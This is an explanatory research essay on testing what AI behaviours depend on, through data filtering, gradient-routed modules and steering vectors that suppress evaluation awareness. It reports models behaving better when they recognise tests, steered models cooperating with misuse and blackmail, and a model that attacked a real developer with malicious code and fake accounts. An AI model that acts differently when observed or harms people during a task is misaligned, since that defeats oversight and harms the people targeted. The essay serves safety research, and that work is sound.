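Fine-tuning can impair a skill unrelated to the training material. Experimenters trained several models on another model's answers to everyday chat requests. The models mostly kept their scores on general knowledge and following instructions, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that require long reasoning. Removing the few mathematics problems from the training data made no difference. Answers from stronger models also did damage, so the weakness of the model that supplied the original answers does not fully explain the decline.

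The experimenters' best explanation is that the models had picked up an unfamiliar style of reasoning and reasoned badly in it. Two results support this. A little training on a model's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of its performance, even though those answers were unrelated to the mathematics tests. Training on lists of numbers written by another model, which should not affect reasoning style, did much less harm.

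This matters for unlearning because researchers often use a language model to write the training text. Suppose they train a model on such text to remove its knowledge of biology, and the model then stops making elaborate plans to deceive users. The plans may have required that knowledge, or the model may have become worse at long chains of reasoning in general. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge would not distinguish these explanations, because it requires little reasoning.

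Researchers can use sham training as a control, training another copy of the model in the same way, with text from the same source, but against knowledge that should not matter for the behavior. If deception also declines in that copy, the lost biology is probably not the reason. Das and Roy's copies suggest a convenient version, in which the copy that lost chemistry serves as a control for the one that lost biology. Their other control edited the same number of randomly chosen components. At small sizes it usually removed less of the hazardous knowledge than LOCUS did, so the choice of components mattered, but this control does not test whether removing some other body of knowledge would have had the same side effects.

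The sham copy should also lose about as much of its own target knowledge as the real copy does. Otherwise it may have had a milder intervention, and its unchanged behavior would prove little.

Relearning tests also need a sham control. If an unlearned model regains its biology score after training on biology, the training may have restored the knowledge, or only the model's usual way of reasoning about questions. Training another copy of the unlearned model on the original model's answers to unrelated questions would help distinguish the two. If that copy's biology score recovers just as quickly, the unlearning probably disrupted how the model answers more than what it knows.

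## Models that never saw the material

Unlearning can leave traces of a skill behind, and it can damage other skills. Researchers can avoid both problems by making sure a model never learns the skill. They train two models from scratch with the same design and settings, leave the documents that teach the skill out of one model's training data, and compare the results. Neither model undergoes unlearning, so any systematic difference between them should come from the data.

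This makes matched models the cleanest test of how the documents contributed to a behavior's development, but it doesn't show whether the ordinary model still uses what it learned from them. Removing the knowledge from the finished model tests that. Suppose articles about safety testing teach a model to answer cautiously, and the caution later becomes a habit that no longer depends on knowledge of tests. A model trained without the articles would never acquire the habit, while a finished model that lost the knowledge would keep it. Similarly, Kawai's rats needed motor cortex to learn the lever sequence but not to perform it afterwards. Conversely, a finished model may depend on a skill for which a model trained without it would have developed a substitute, much as zebrafish with a lifelong gene knockout can compensate for the missing gene.

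### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with text on hazardous biology included and others with it filtered out. The filters used a list of 6,178 specialized terms that a language model extracted from papers on the subject. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the web pages in the first stage of training and 9% of the higher-quality text in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored almost half of them. Even the most elaborate version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

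| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer judged separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The biology questions came from WMDP, where always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right without any knowledge of the subject. For the multiple-choice test, O'Brien's group therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other biology test, the model never sees the options side by side, and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability. The filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on that test but not on the multiple-choice test, where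 they may still have picked up some clues from the options or inferred some answers from general biology.

The filtered models might also have done worse because the filter had removed biology exams, leaving them with less practice at multiple-choice questions. To check, the group trained an unfiltered and a weakly filtered model on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, which it had also screened with the blocklist. Both models improved by about 2 percentage points on hazardous biology, but the gap between them stayed just under 10 points, so lack of practice was not the reason.

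The missing knowledge was also hard to add later. The group fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from papers on hazardous biology, including papers that WMDP's creators had used to write the questions. The filtered models resisted this retraining much better than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. By comparison, 100 steps restored most of the biology that LOCUS had removed, as described in the previous section. Models like these could supply the baseline that relearning tests usually lack.

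### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

O'Brien's group also gave the models the missing facts in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. An expert should be able to answer each question from memory, while anyone else should find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

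The filtered models could still read a technical passage and use it to answer a question, so their low scores probably came from missing facts, not from a general difficulty with biology. In a capability ablation, supplying the passage would be a rescue that requires no change to the weights. Filtered models that also underwent circuit breaking did badly even with the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes hazardous biology, wherever the information comes from. If a behavior disappeared afterward, researchers could not tell whether it had depended on the facts or on the ability to think about the subject at all.

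Adding the missing facts to the prompt could also test what causes a behavior. If a model trained without certain facts doesn't deceive its users, researchers could supply those facts in the prompt and see whether deception appears. They would need a control prompt with an irrelevant passage of the same length, because any long technical passage might change how the model behaves. If deception did not appear, the facts might have mattered only during training, or the passage might be a poor substitute for knowledge the model can recall and combine freely. Each of the 1,000 biology questions required only one abstract, so the filtered models' success on them does not show that a prompt can replace expertise.

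### Removing text about AI, and adding it

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used matched models to study a propensity, testing whether a model behaves worse because its training data contains so much about AI systems behaving badly. Their models had the same size and design as O'Brien's. They trained one on data from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. For others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems face a high-stakes decision and choose either the aligned or the misaligned option.

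The researchers tested the models on 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the current model's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. All models received the same post-training, about 2 million example conversations followed by DPO. After post-training, the researchers used several system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the question.

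| Training text | Before post-training | After, no role given | After, "AI assistant" | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned examples added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Unfiltered, aligned examples added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, aligned examples added | 4.2% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 7.3% |

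Adding aligned examples lowered the rate more than removing text about AI did. Before post-training, adding examples lowered it by 36 percentage points and removing text lowered it by 14. After post-training, the reductions were 22 to 29 points and 4 to 10 points, depending on the system prompt.

Before post-training, filtering may matter about as much whether or not a model has seen aligned examples. Tice and colleagues conclude that it contributes little once a model has seen them, because it then lowers the rate only from 9.2% to 4.2%. But a rate of 9.2% can't fall by 14 points, which is how much filtering lowers the rate without those examples. If we convert the rates into scores with the σ curve from the first section, filtering lowers the score by about 0.6 without the aligned examples and 0.8 with them. Filtering made no such difference when the researchers added the aligned examples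 only at the very end of pretraining, or when they tested models after post-training without a role in the prompt.

The comparison between removing and adding text is also uneven. The filter removed general discussion of AI, whereas the added documents closely matched the test, with about 2,800 aligned documents for each question. To check that the models had not just memorized answers, the researchers held back 1,503 questions based on a textbook and wrote no documents for them. Filtering lowered the rate on these questions from 40% to 22%, and aligned examples lowered it to 6%. The effect therefore extended to new questions, though these covered similar risks. Old novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion helped much less. Adding a little well-targeted text can evidently have more effect than removing a lot of general text, but the experiment does not show that adding text always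 works better.

The misaligned examples raised the rate of misaligned actions before post-training, but afterwards the model trained on them chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model. When the researchers added such examples only late in pretraining, the rate stayed above the unfiltered model's. Tice's group suggests that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. The same post-training had different effects on models with different pretraining, so anyone who compared the models only before or only after post-training could have reached opposite conclusions about whether stories about misaligned AI make models safer.

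O'Brien and colleagues had suggested that filtering works better against knowledge than against propensities. Precise facts appear in only a small share of documents, but a model needs no special facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. They tested this idea on two smaller models from another group, one of which had trained on text without toxic and harmful material. That model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was more likely to comply when the prompt was full of examples of compliance. Tice's results partly fit this idea. Filtering reduced misaligned choices, but post-training erased much of the difference.

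### Other differences between matched models

Filters remove much more than their targets. On labeled test documents, O'Brien's blocklist caught about 98% of the hazardous ones, but roughly half of everything it flagged was harmless. That share is probably higher in ordinary web text, where hazardous biology is rarer. For another model, the group used a classifier that removed only documents it rated at least 50% likely to be hazardous. This removed 0.94% of the web pages, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist. If the classifier was right, about nine in ten of the pages that the blocklist removed were harmless. Tice's blocklist removed any document containing the word "transformer", which can mean a kind of neural network or a piece of electrical equipment. So a filtered model may behave differently because it knows less about medicine or engineering.

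Filters also miss some of the material they target. If O'Brien's blocklist missed 2% of the hazardous web pages, and the classifier's count is about right, the filtered models still trained on almost 80,000 of them.

Both groups kept the total amount of training the same, so they had to replace the text they removed. Tice's group repeated randomly chosen documents from the remaining data. For the weakly filtered model, O'Brien's group filled the gap in the second stage with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. That model got 54% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 47% for both the unfiltered and the strongly filtered models. Removing hazardous biology should not improve this skill, so either the replacement text or chance differences between training runs must have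 caused the 7-point difference.

Repeating each run would show how much of a difference is due to chance, but Tice's group could not afford to, estimating that one of its models costs about $35,000 to train. The margins of error in that study reflect only different wordings and orders of the questions. Researchers could also run a sham control by filtering out an equally large body of text on an irrelevant subject, replacing it in the same way, and measuring how much the target behavior changes. Neither group reports such a control.

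A lack of knowledge can also make a model's answers more random, which a test may record as a change in character. On a personality test, Tice's filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one on traits such as narcissism. The researchers think it had little idea how an AI system should behave, and so answered closer to chance. On their main test, the unfiltered model may be the one answering more randomly, since its rate of 44.7% is close to the 50% expected by chance. It was also the most likely to favor an option because of its position, which pushes the rate toward 50% because the researchers averaged over both orders. This bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If a model with a true rate of 31% picked the first option regardless of content a fifth of the time, its measured rate would be about 35%, well below 44.7%.

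A model can learn a skill from data that does not seem to be about that skill. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network that learned to compress and redraw handwritten digits from 0 to 4. It could also redraw 5 to 9 quite accurately, although it had never trained on them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with children's stories. It measures a skill by its compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict the same kind of text equally well. A model trained on no stories about deadlines still had a ratio of 0.65 on them, because predicting such a story mostly requires knowing ordinary English. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was wider in larger models trained on realistic data. Roland's group suspects that larger models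 learn more subject-specific knowledge, which other text can't teach.

### Skills that researchers can switch off

Some researchers train a single model in a way that confines a skill to a known part of the network, so that they can delete that part later.

In ordinary training, every example can change weights throughout the network. In gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues multiply the training signal by a mask, usually of zeros and ones, so that certain examples change only certain weights. The mask affects how the model learns from an example, but not how it computes its answer. To make a skill removable, they add neurons to some layers, direct most of the learning from examples of that skill into those neurons, and delete them after training. A few steps of training on other material then repair any damage from the deletion.

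The researchers don't have to label every relevant example. In one experiment, they directed everything a model learned from predicting the word "California" into a single number in its activations. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number, without being directed there. They call this absorption. Once part of a network specializes in a subject, it also tends to take up what the model learns from unlabeled examples of that subject. With a filter, by contrast, an unlabeled document stays in the training data, and the whole model learns from it.

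Roland's group, from the company AE Studio and Anthropic, used this idea in gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They add a small module for each restricted subject to every feed-forward layer, next to the large core that handles everything else. The layer's output is

core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. Training always changes the module, but changes the core and other shared parts only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. On general text, training always changes the core, and the modules are usually off. Occasionally a random module is on, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

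The main GRAM model had 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With modules switched off, it performed about as well on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects as models trained separately on filtered data. Brief fine-tuning on a removed subject restored about as little of it as in the filtered models, but largely reversed the effects of an unlearning method that was also tested. When only half of the training data had labels, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, as expected from absorption.

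GRAM takes about as much computation as training one ordinary model, whereas filtering took five separate training runs to produce the same five combinations of subjects. GRAM does make the model larger. Its four modules together add about 200 million weights, although at most 10% more of each feed-forward layer is active at once. The researchers tested models with up to 5 billion weights, but trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. They have not shown that the method works at the scale of leading models, and they warn that perhaps no method can separate subjects that overlap heavily.

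GRAM has two advantages over separate models in ablation experiments. Researchers can compare the same weights with and without the skill, and restore the skill immediately by switching the module back on. They can also vary the strength of the ablation, because each m can take any value between 0 and 1. As Roland's group raised m for a subject, the model's ability in that subject increased to its usual level, while its performance on general text stayed the same.

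The main difficulty is that this way of training may change what a behavior depends on. The model learns from general text mostly with its virology module off, so what it learns there is unlikely to depend on the module. If switching off the module left deception unchanged, that might be because deception had developed without it, even though an ordinary model might have used its knowledge of virology to deceive. Researchers could leave the module on during post-training, when many of the behaviors that concern them develop. But Roland and colleagues do not know whether post-training would preserve or weaken the separation between core and modules.

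Their experiments measured how well models predict text, not what the models tend to do. Cloud's group came closer to testing behavior by training a simple agent to approach two kinds of squares on a grid, diamonds and ghosts. Deleting the part that had specialized in ghosts made the agent favor diamonds, even when only 1% of the training data had labels. However, the deletion removed a tendency directly, rather than a skill that the tendency might depend on.

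## Suppressing a model's sense that it is being tested

Preference training almost stopped one model from mentioning tests, but the model may still have been able to recognize them. Researchers can target the recognition more directly by computing a steering vector that represents being tested and subtracting it from the model's activations while it runs. As in any run-time ablation, the weights stay the same.

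These experiments suppress a model's ability to recognize a test and measure whether it still behaves well. If the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test, it should then behave worse, and developers could learn before release how it is likely to treat real users. Anthropic has run such experiments on several of its Claude models and found moderate increases in misbehavior. But when a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the method on another model, steering with a vector about which shelf a book is on had about as large an effect as steering with one about being tested. An increase in misbehavior is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model had been behaving well because it recognized a test.

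### Building the vector

As with the aphasia vectors, researchers subtract the model's activations on one kind of text from its activations on another. Here the texts come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether the model is undergoing a test:

v = average of [h(test) − h(no test)]

While the model responds to a safety test, the researchers replace each activation h at a particular layer with h − c × v, where c is the steering strength.

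For example, in a layer with only two numbers, a text about a test might produce (3, 1) and its partner (1, 1), so the vector would be the difference, (2, 0). If the activation during a later conversation is (4, 5), subtracting half the vector gives (3, 5). Real layers have thousands of numbers, and researchers often steer many layers at once.

The vector captures everything that consistently differs between the two sides of the text pairs, including differences the researchers didn't intend. In one of Anthropic's pairs, the first text describes an AI being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second describes an AI having a conversation, so the vector may represent simulation as much as testing. Subtracting it also pushes the model toward the second text, so a change in behavior could come from a stronger sense of having a conversation as well as a weaker sense of being tested.

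### Results for Claude models

Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in 2025. During training, the model's internal features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger, and these features were activated by emails designed to lure it into blackmail. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, suppressing them made the model mention tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that Anthropic also used pairs of texts, one introducing a scenario as fictional and the other as real.

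A model also needs to notice fake or suspicious content in ordinary use, such as when a user tries to trick it. Suppressing the feature that helps it do this could therefore make the model easier to fool, whether or not it had been behaving well because it thought it was being tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with four vectors. Two came from prompts by Hua's group that describe a situation as an evaluation or as something else. The third contrasted fiction with reality, and the fourth contrasted testing with conversation. As controls, the researchers built vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a sentence about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. They steered all layers at a strength equal to a tenth of the average size of the middle layer's activations, roughly the most they could use before the model began to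 produce garbled or otherwise unusual text.

Anthropic's automated audits score a model's behavior across many simulated interactions. In these audits, subtracting the vector for testing versus conversation moderately increased misaligned behavior and reduced the model's remarks about being tested. The other three vectors and the sham controls had much smaller effects on both. Most of the increase came from the model cooperating with users who wanted to misuse it and complying with harmful system prompts. Self-preservation, power-seeking and unprompted deception increased less.

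Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview describes steering an early version of the model with three new vectors, which an automated pipeline built from descriptions of AI agents. The first vector contrasted agents that recognize a test with agents that do not, the second monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the third agents that act differently when observed with agents that do not. The researchers again included the train among the sham controls.

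| Model | Effect of steering on misaligned behavior in audits | Steered model compared with other models, unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Moderate increase with one of four vectors | Worse than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, better than Sonnet 4.5 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Moderate increase with all three vectors | Better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

In Mythos Preview, too, the largest increase was in cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Anthropic's account of this experiment is slightly inconsistent. It says all three vectors had moderate effects, then mentions smaller effects from "the other evaluation awareness vectors", although there were no others. This wording may be left over from the Opus 4.6 card, where the same phrase appears and makes sense.

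The third Mythos vector is also harder to interpret than the first. Subtracting it may suppress the idea of acting differently when observed, which is a propensity, without affecting whether the model recognizes a test. If so, an increase in misbehavior would not show what happens when the model fails to recognize a test.

Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests much more often than earlier models, and its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the effects of this awareness on behavior as modest so far.

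### What the increases and the zeros mean

Anthropic gives two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Or considering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognizes attempted misuse, including in real use. In the second case, steering removes a skill that also protects real users, so the steered model poorly predicts how the released one will behave.

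Steering the model on harmless requests as well could help compare these interpretations. If it also grants more of the odd but innocent requests it used to refuse, the vector has probably made it less suspicious or more compliant in general. That could also explain the increase in cooperation with misuse, though test recognition might still have an effect.

Steering produced misbehavior in only some tests. In three scenarios that tempted Opus 4.6 to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, misaligned behavior stayed near zero with every vector, even when the model mentioned tests much less. Its scores for sycophancy and helping to deceive a user also stayed near zero. Steering also did not change its accuracy on two sets of biology questions, so there was no sign that it had been deliberately underperforming.

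These results are reassuring, but a large change can be missed when the rate is near zero. On the σ scale from the first section, if a model's score for blackmail rose from −10 to −7, its blackmail rate would rise from about 0.005% to about 0.09%. Researchers who ran the scenario a few hundred times would probably see no blackmail at either rate. A more tempting scenario, with a rate well above zero before steering, would make such a change easier to detect.

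The steering also left the model with some awareness that it was being tested. Anthropic checked this in the blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracle described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response, and the researchers counted the response as aware if any description suggested awareness of a test. Steering almost eliminated remarks about being tested. It also substantially reduced unstated awareness by this measure, though the level stayed fairly high.

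Counting a response as aware if the oracle detects awareness in just one token probably exaggerates how much awareness remained. If the oracle mistakenly detected awareness in 2% of tokens, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 64% of responses from a model with no awareness. But if much of the awareness did remain, the lack of blackmail does not show how the model would act without that awareness.

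A model may also have more than one sufficient reason to behave well. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on an illegal online market and refused to buy weapons-grade uranium. Its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, while a tool that translates its activations into text described a safety evaluation. If concern about proliferation was enough for the refusal, the model would still refuse when its recognition of the test was suppressed, just as the coding model with two ways to cheat keeps cheating when it loses one.

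### Models whose answer is known

Nobody knows how a Claude model would behave if it had no idea it was being tested, so it is hard to check whether steering reproduces that behavior. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) built the type-hint model to allow such a check. Steering made this model act during evaluations as it does in ordinary use.

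The researchers computed the vector from the original model, before it had learned to associate type hints with tests. The vector could therefore hardly have captured that association, and it more likely worked by weakening the model's recognition of a test. It could still have made type hints less common in general, so the rate in ordinary use matters as much here as it did after preference training.

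Donnelly and colleagues later steered the model that puts a section sign in its answers when it believes it is being tested. They used a vector from Hua's group, again computed on the original model, and compared it with plain instructions. The table shows how often the sign appeared.

| Prompts | No intervention | Vector toward deployment | Told it is deployed | Told it is not being evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
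| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 61.0% | 0.9% |
| WildChat (real users' requests) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The steering vector almost eliminated the sign of test awareness on harmful requests (HarmBench) but left it in nine out of ten answers to exam questions (MMLU). It lowered the score by similar amounts on the σ scale, about 3.3 on HarmBench and 3.5 on MMLU, but the MMLU score started too high for that reduction to be enough. Steering may therefore fail on the most obvious tests, where developers most need it.

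Telling the model it was not being evaluated worked much better than the vector. Telling it it was deployed did little, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The model had learned its rule from documents about evaluation, so a direct statement about evaluation may affect it more than it would an ordinary model.

The same vector was one of the ten probes that had failed to predict the sign reliably, with a median score of 0.485, where 0.5 is chance. A vector can evidently change a behavior without tracking which prompts the model recognizes as tests. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the model's own representation of being tested.

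Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested may not make it behave worse, even if the vector suppresses nothing else. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered several open reasoning models toward and away from test awareness, and found that the same steering made some models safer and others less safe. They point out that a model that recognizes a test may try to pass it, but may also comply more readily with a harmful request because it sees no real-world consequences. If both happen in the same model on different prompts, suppressing recognition could change many individual answers while leaving the average rate of harmful compliance unchanged.

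"Being tested" may be too broad a description of what these models respond to, because the kind of test matters too. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B, made from pairs of texts that differ in whether a program or a person evaluates the answers. Steering toward grading by a program made the model behave worse in some scenarios. The experimenters suggest that models may have learned to act well in alignment tests but to cheat where a program hands out the reward. In a comment, a reader asks whether the vector works by adding the program or by removing the person. The reader's follow-up experiments included a vector for human grading, and steering toward human grading reduced misalignment in one set of scenarios.

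### A vector about a bookshelf

The institute's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in the blackmail scenario. They used Anthropic's pairs of texts and some irrelevant pairs. The texts in one irrelevant pair differed only in whether someone placed a book on the top or bottom shelf.

In *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's work, Smith reports that the book vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for evaluation versus deployment. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered toward the bottom shelf, but when steered toward the top shelf it never did and often remarked on being in an evaluation. The team also tested the steered model on mathematics and software tool use to check that steering had not severely damaged it.

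If an irrelevant vector can produce blackmail, then blackmail under an evaluation vector does not show that the vector's meaning caused it, which seriously weakens the simplest version of the argument. General damage to the model would not easily explain the result either, because the book vector had opposite effects in its two directions.

But the book vector may not be a proper sham control, because it also changed how often the model said it was being tested. If it affected blackmail by changing how often the model recognized the test, the experiment would support the idea that this recognition restrains the model. Alternatively, both vectors may have affected something else, such as how closely the model reads the emails, which then changed both its remarks about being tested and its rate of blackmail.

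Some of the results are hard to explain by recognition of the test alone. The effect of a vector did not always grow with its strength, and sometimes reversed. Steering with one vector could also make the model mention testing less often and, in the responses that didn't mention it, blackmail less often. If steering only removed a recognition that had been preventing blackmail, those responses should have contained at least as much blackmail as before. In the earlier experiments on self-repair, later components responded almost in proportion to the strength of the intervention, but here the effect at one strength is little help in predicting the effect at the next.

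The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real changes in behavior under test, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. That seems reasonable. Anthropic's sham controls had much smaller effects on Opus 4.6 than its best vector did, and GLM-5 may be more sensitive to irrelevant vectors. But Anthropic describes using only "several" controls. If the effects of irrelevant vectors vary as widely in Opus 4.6 as they did in GLM-5, a few could all be small by chance.

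The team also tried vectors that change what the model thinks a test is for, such as measuring its abilities instead of its safety. Early results suggest these may work at least as well as vectors meant to hide the test. A model steered this way could still correctly believe that it is being tested, so the intervention might disturb less of its other reasoning.

### What makes a control fair

A fair sham control should disturb the model about as much as the real vector without representing the same concept. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows that common controls can violate either requirement. Its main experiment used a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong, so it is not direct evidence about evaluation awareness, but the vector is built the same way.

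Researchers usually give the control the same length as the real vector, or scale both relative to the model's activations, as Anthropic did. But a model may be much more sensitive in one direction than in another. Luo and colleagues instead adjust the strength of each vector until it has the same effect on unrelated text. They measure this effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over possible next tokens of p × log(p/q)

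Here p is a token's probability in the original model and q is its probability in the steered one. The divergence is 0 if steering changes nothing. Luo's group set every vector to produce a divergence between 0.09 and 0.11. For two equally likely tokens, a divergence of 0.1 corresponds to a change in the odds from 50–50 to about 71–29.

For weak steering, the divergence grows with the square of the strength. If one direction has four times the divergence of another at the same strength, researchers need to halve the first direction's strength to match their divergences. They choose the strength without looking at the behavior they want to explain, since they could otherwise tune the real vector until it had a larger effect than the control vectors.

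Luo and colleagues compared the real vector with 320 controls of each of three kinds:

- Random directions, which have no intended relation to anything the model represents.
- Random mixtures of the eight directions in which the model's activations vary most.
- Directions built from the same pairs of texts as the real vector, after a coin toss for each pair decides whether to swap its two sides.

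The real vector shifted the model's preference toward the intended answers by 4.23 logits on average. The table compares the controls with the real vector, where a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

| Kind of control | 95% of controls had an effect below | Controls that matched or beat the real vector | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
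| Mixtures of the main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Pairs swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Random directions are a weak control because the space has so many dimensions. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√d in a space with d dimensions, or 0.014 if d is 5,000, so nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to the real vector. They still had 26% of its effect on average. Controls with a cosine of about 0.3 with the real vector, which point in a clearly different direction, had 73%. A vector that only loosely resembles the intended concept could therefore easily have a larger effect than every random direction.

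The controls with swapped pairs have the opposite problem. Swapping about half of the pairs is meant to cancel the concept, but it rarely does so exactly. The remainder may point partly along the original vector, and scaling it up to the required strength restores much of the effect. Using more pairs doesn't necessarily help, because the leftover concept and the other leftover differences shrink at the same rate. All four controls that matched or beat the real vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, so they were nearly copies.

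With these controls, the real vector narrowly failed the strict standard that Luo's group had set in advance, which required the estimated chance of a control doing at least as well to be below 1%. This chance is estimated as (1 + number of controls that match or beat the real vector)/(1 + number of controls), which for the swapped pairs is 5/321, or 1.6%. A handful of controls proves little, because with only three, the estimate is 25% even if the real vector beats them all.

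The standard can be met. A vector that made models continue English text in French passed a similar test in two models, although the researchers found that even those passes depended on fairly strict assumptions about the controls.

The same comparison could help explain the bookshelf result. If the book vector has a cosine of 0.3 or more with the evaluation vector, its large effect would be unsurprising, and researchers should choose another control. If the two vectors are nearly perpendicular and disturb unrelated text equally, the result would count much more strongly against the claim that the evaluation vector works through its meaning. Calculating the cosine requires only the two vectors, so researchers can easily do it before any safety test.

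Luo and colleagues also checked whether their vector did what its name suggested. On new questions, it improved scores when the user was wrong, in both models and on both measures. But in three of these four cases, it lowered scores when the user was right. The vector had apparently made the models disagree with users in general. No control vector would have revealed this, because the problem was how the researchers had described the behavior. The harmless requests suggested earlier for Claude would provide the same kind of check.

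### Changing the belief without a vector

Researchers can also intervene on what the model writes or reads, which makes it easier to see what they changed. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues added statements about being tested to models' reasoning or removed them. As Donnelly and colleagues note, this changed how often the models took covert actions (secretly breaking rules or withholding information). The models did so less often when their reasoning contained such statements.

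This is good evidence that the written thought can affect the behavior, but it does not show how much recognition matters when the model leaves it unstated. The effect probably also depends on the model, since Knecht's group found a contrasting result.

Another approach is to remove whatever makes the model recognize the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that a model's awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the surrounding scenario was realistic. Removing instructions that ask a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated the awareness even in capable models. This avoids the side effects of a vector, but a model that no longer reflects on its situation may behave differently for that reason alone.

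In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model reasoned that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably real, but apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test. The accident gave the UK AI Security Institute a chance to test this belief about what was real.

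*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly thought nobody real would be harmed, correcting that belief should have made it attack less. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

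So the model could usually recognize the harm when asked, but still attacked. It may have written down the mistaken belief as a justification for an attack it would have made anyway. Or it may not have believed the correction, since a statement that a target is real could itself be part of a test. Asking the model during the replay whether the target was real would help separate these explanations, although the question might make it consider something it would otherwise have ignored.

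Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay and more often wrote that they were being tested. Recognizing the test may have restrained them, or their training may have made them both more careful and more likely to suspect a test. Subtracting a test-awareness vector from one of these models during the replay, alongside controls matched on unrelated text, would test more directly which explanation is right.

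## What the cases share, where they differ, and the design they call for

In each of the eight cases, the first result suggested a simple conclusion that later evidence contradicted or put in doubt. For example, silencing Nif suggested the finches needed it to sing, but their songs returned after researchers destroyed it. The table compares what went missing in each case, how much chance the system had to adapt, and which of the four assumptions caused problems.

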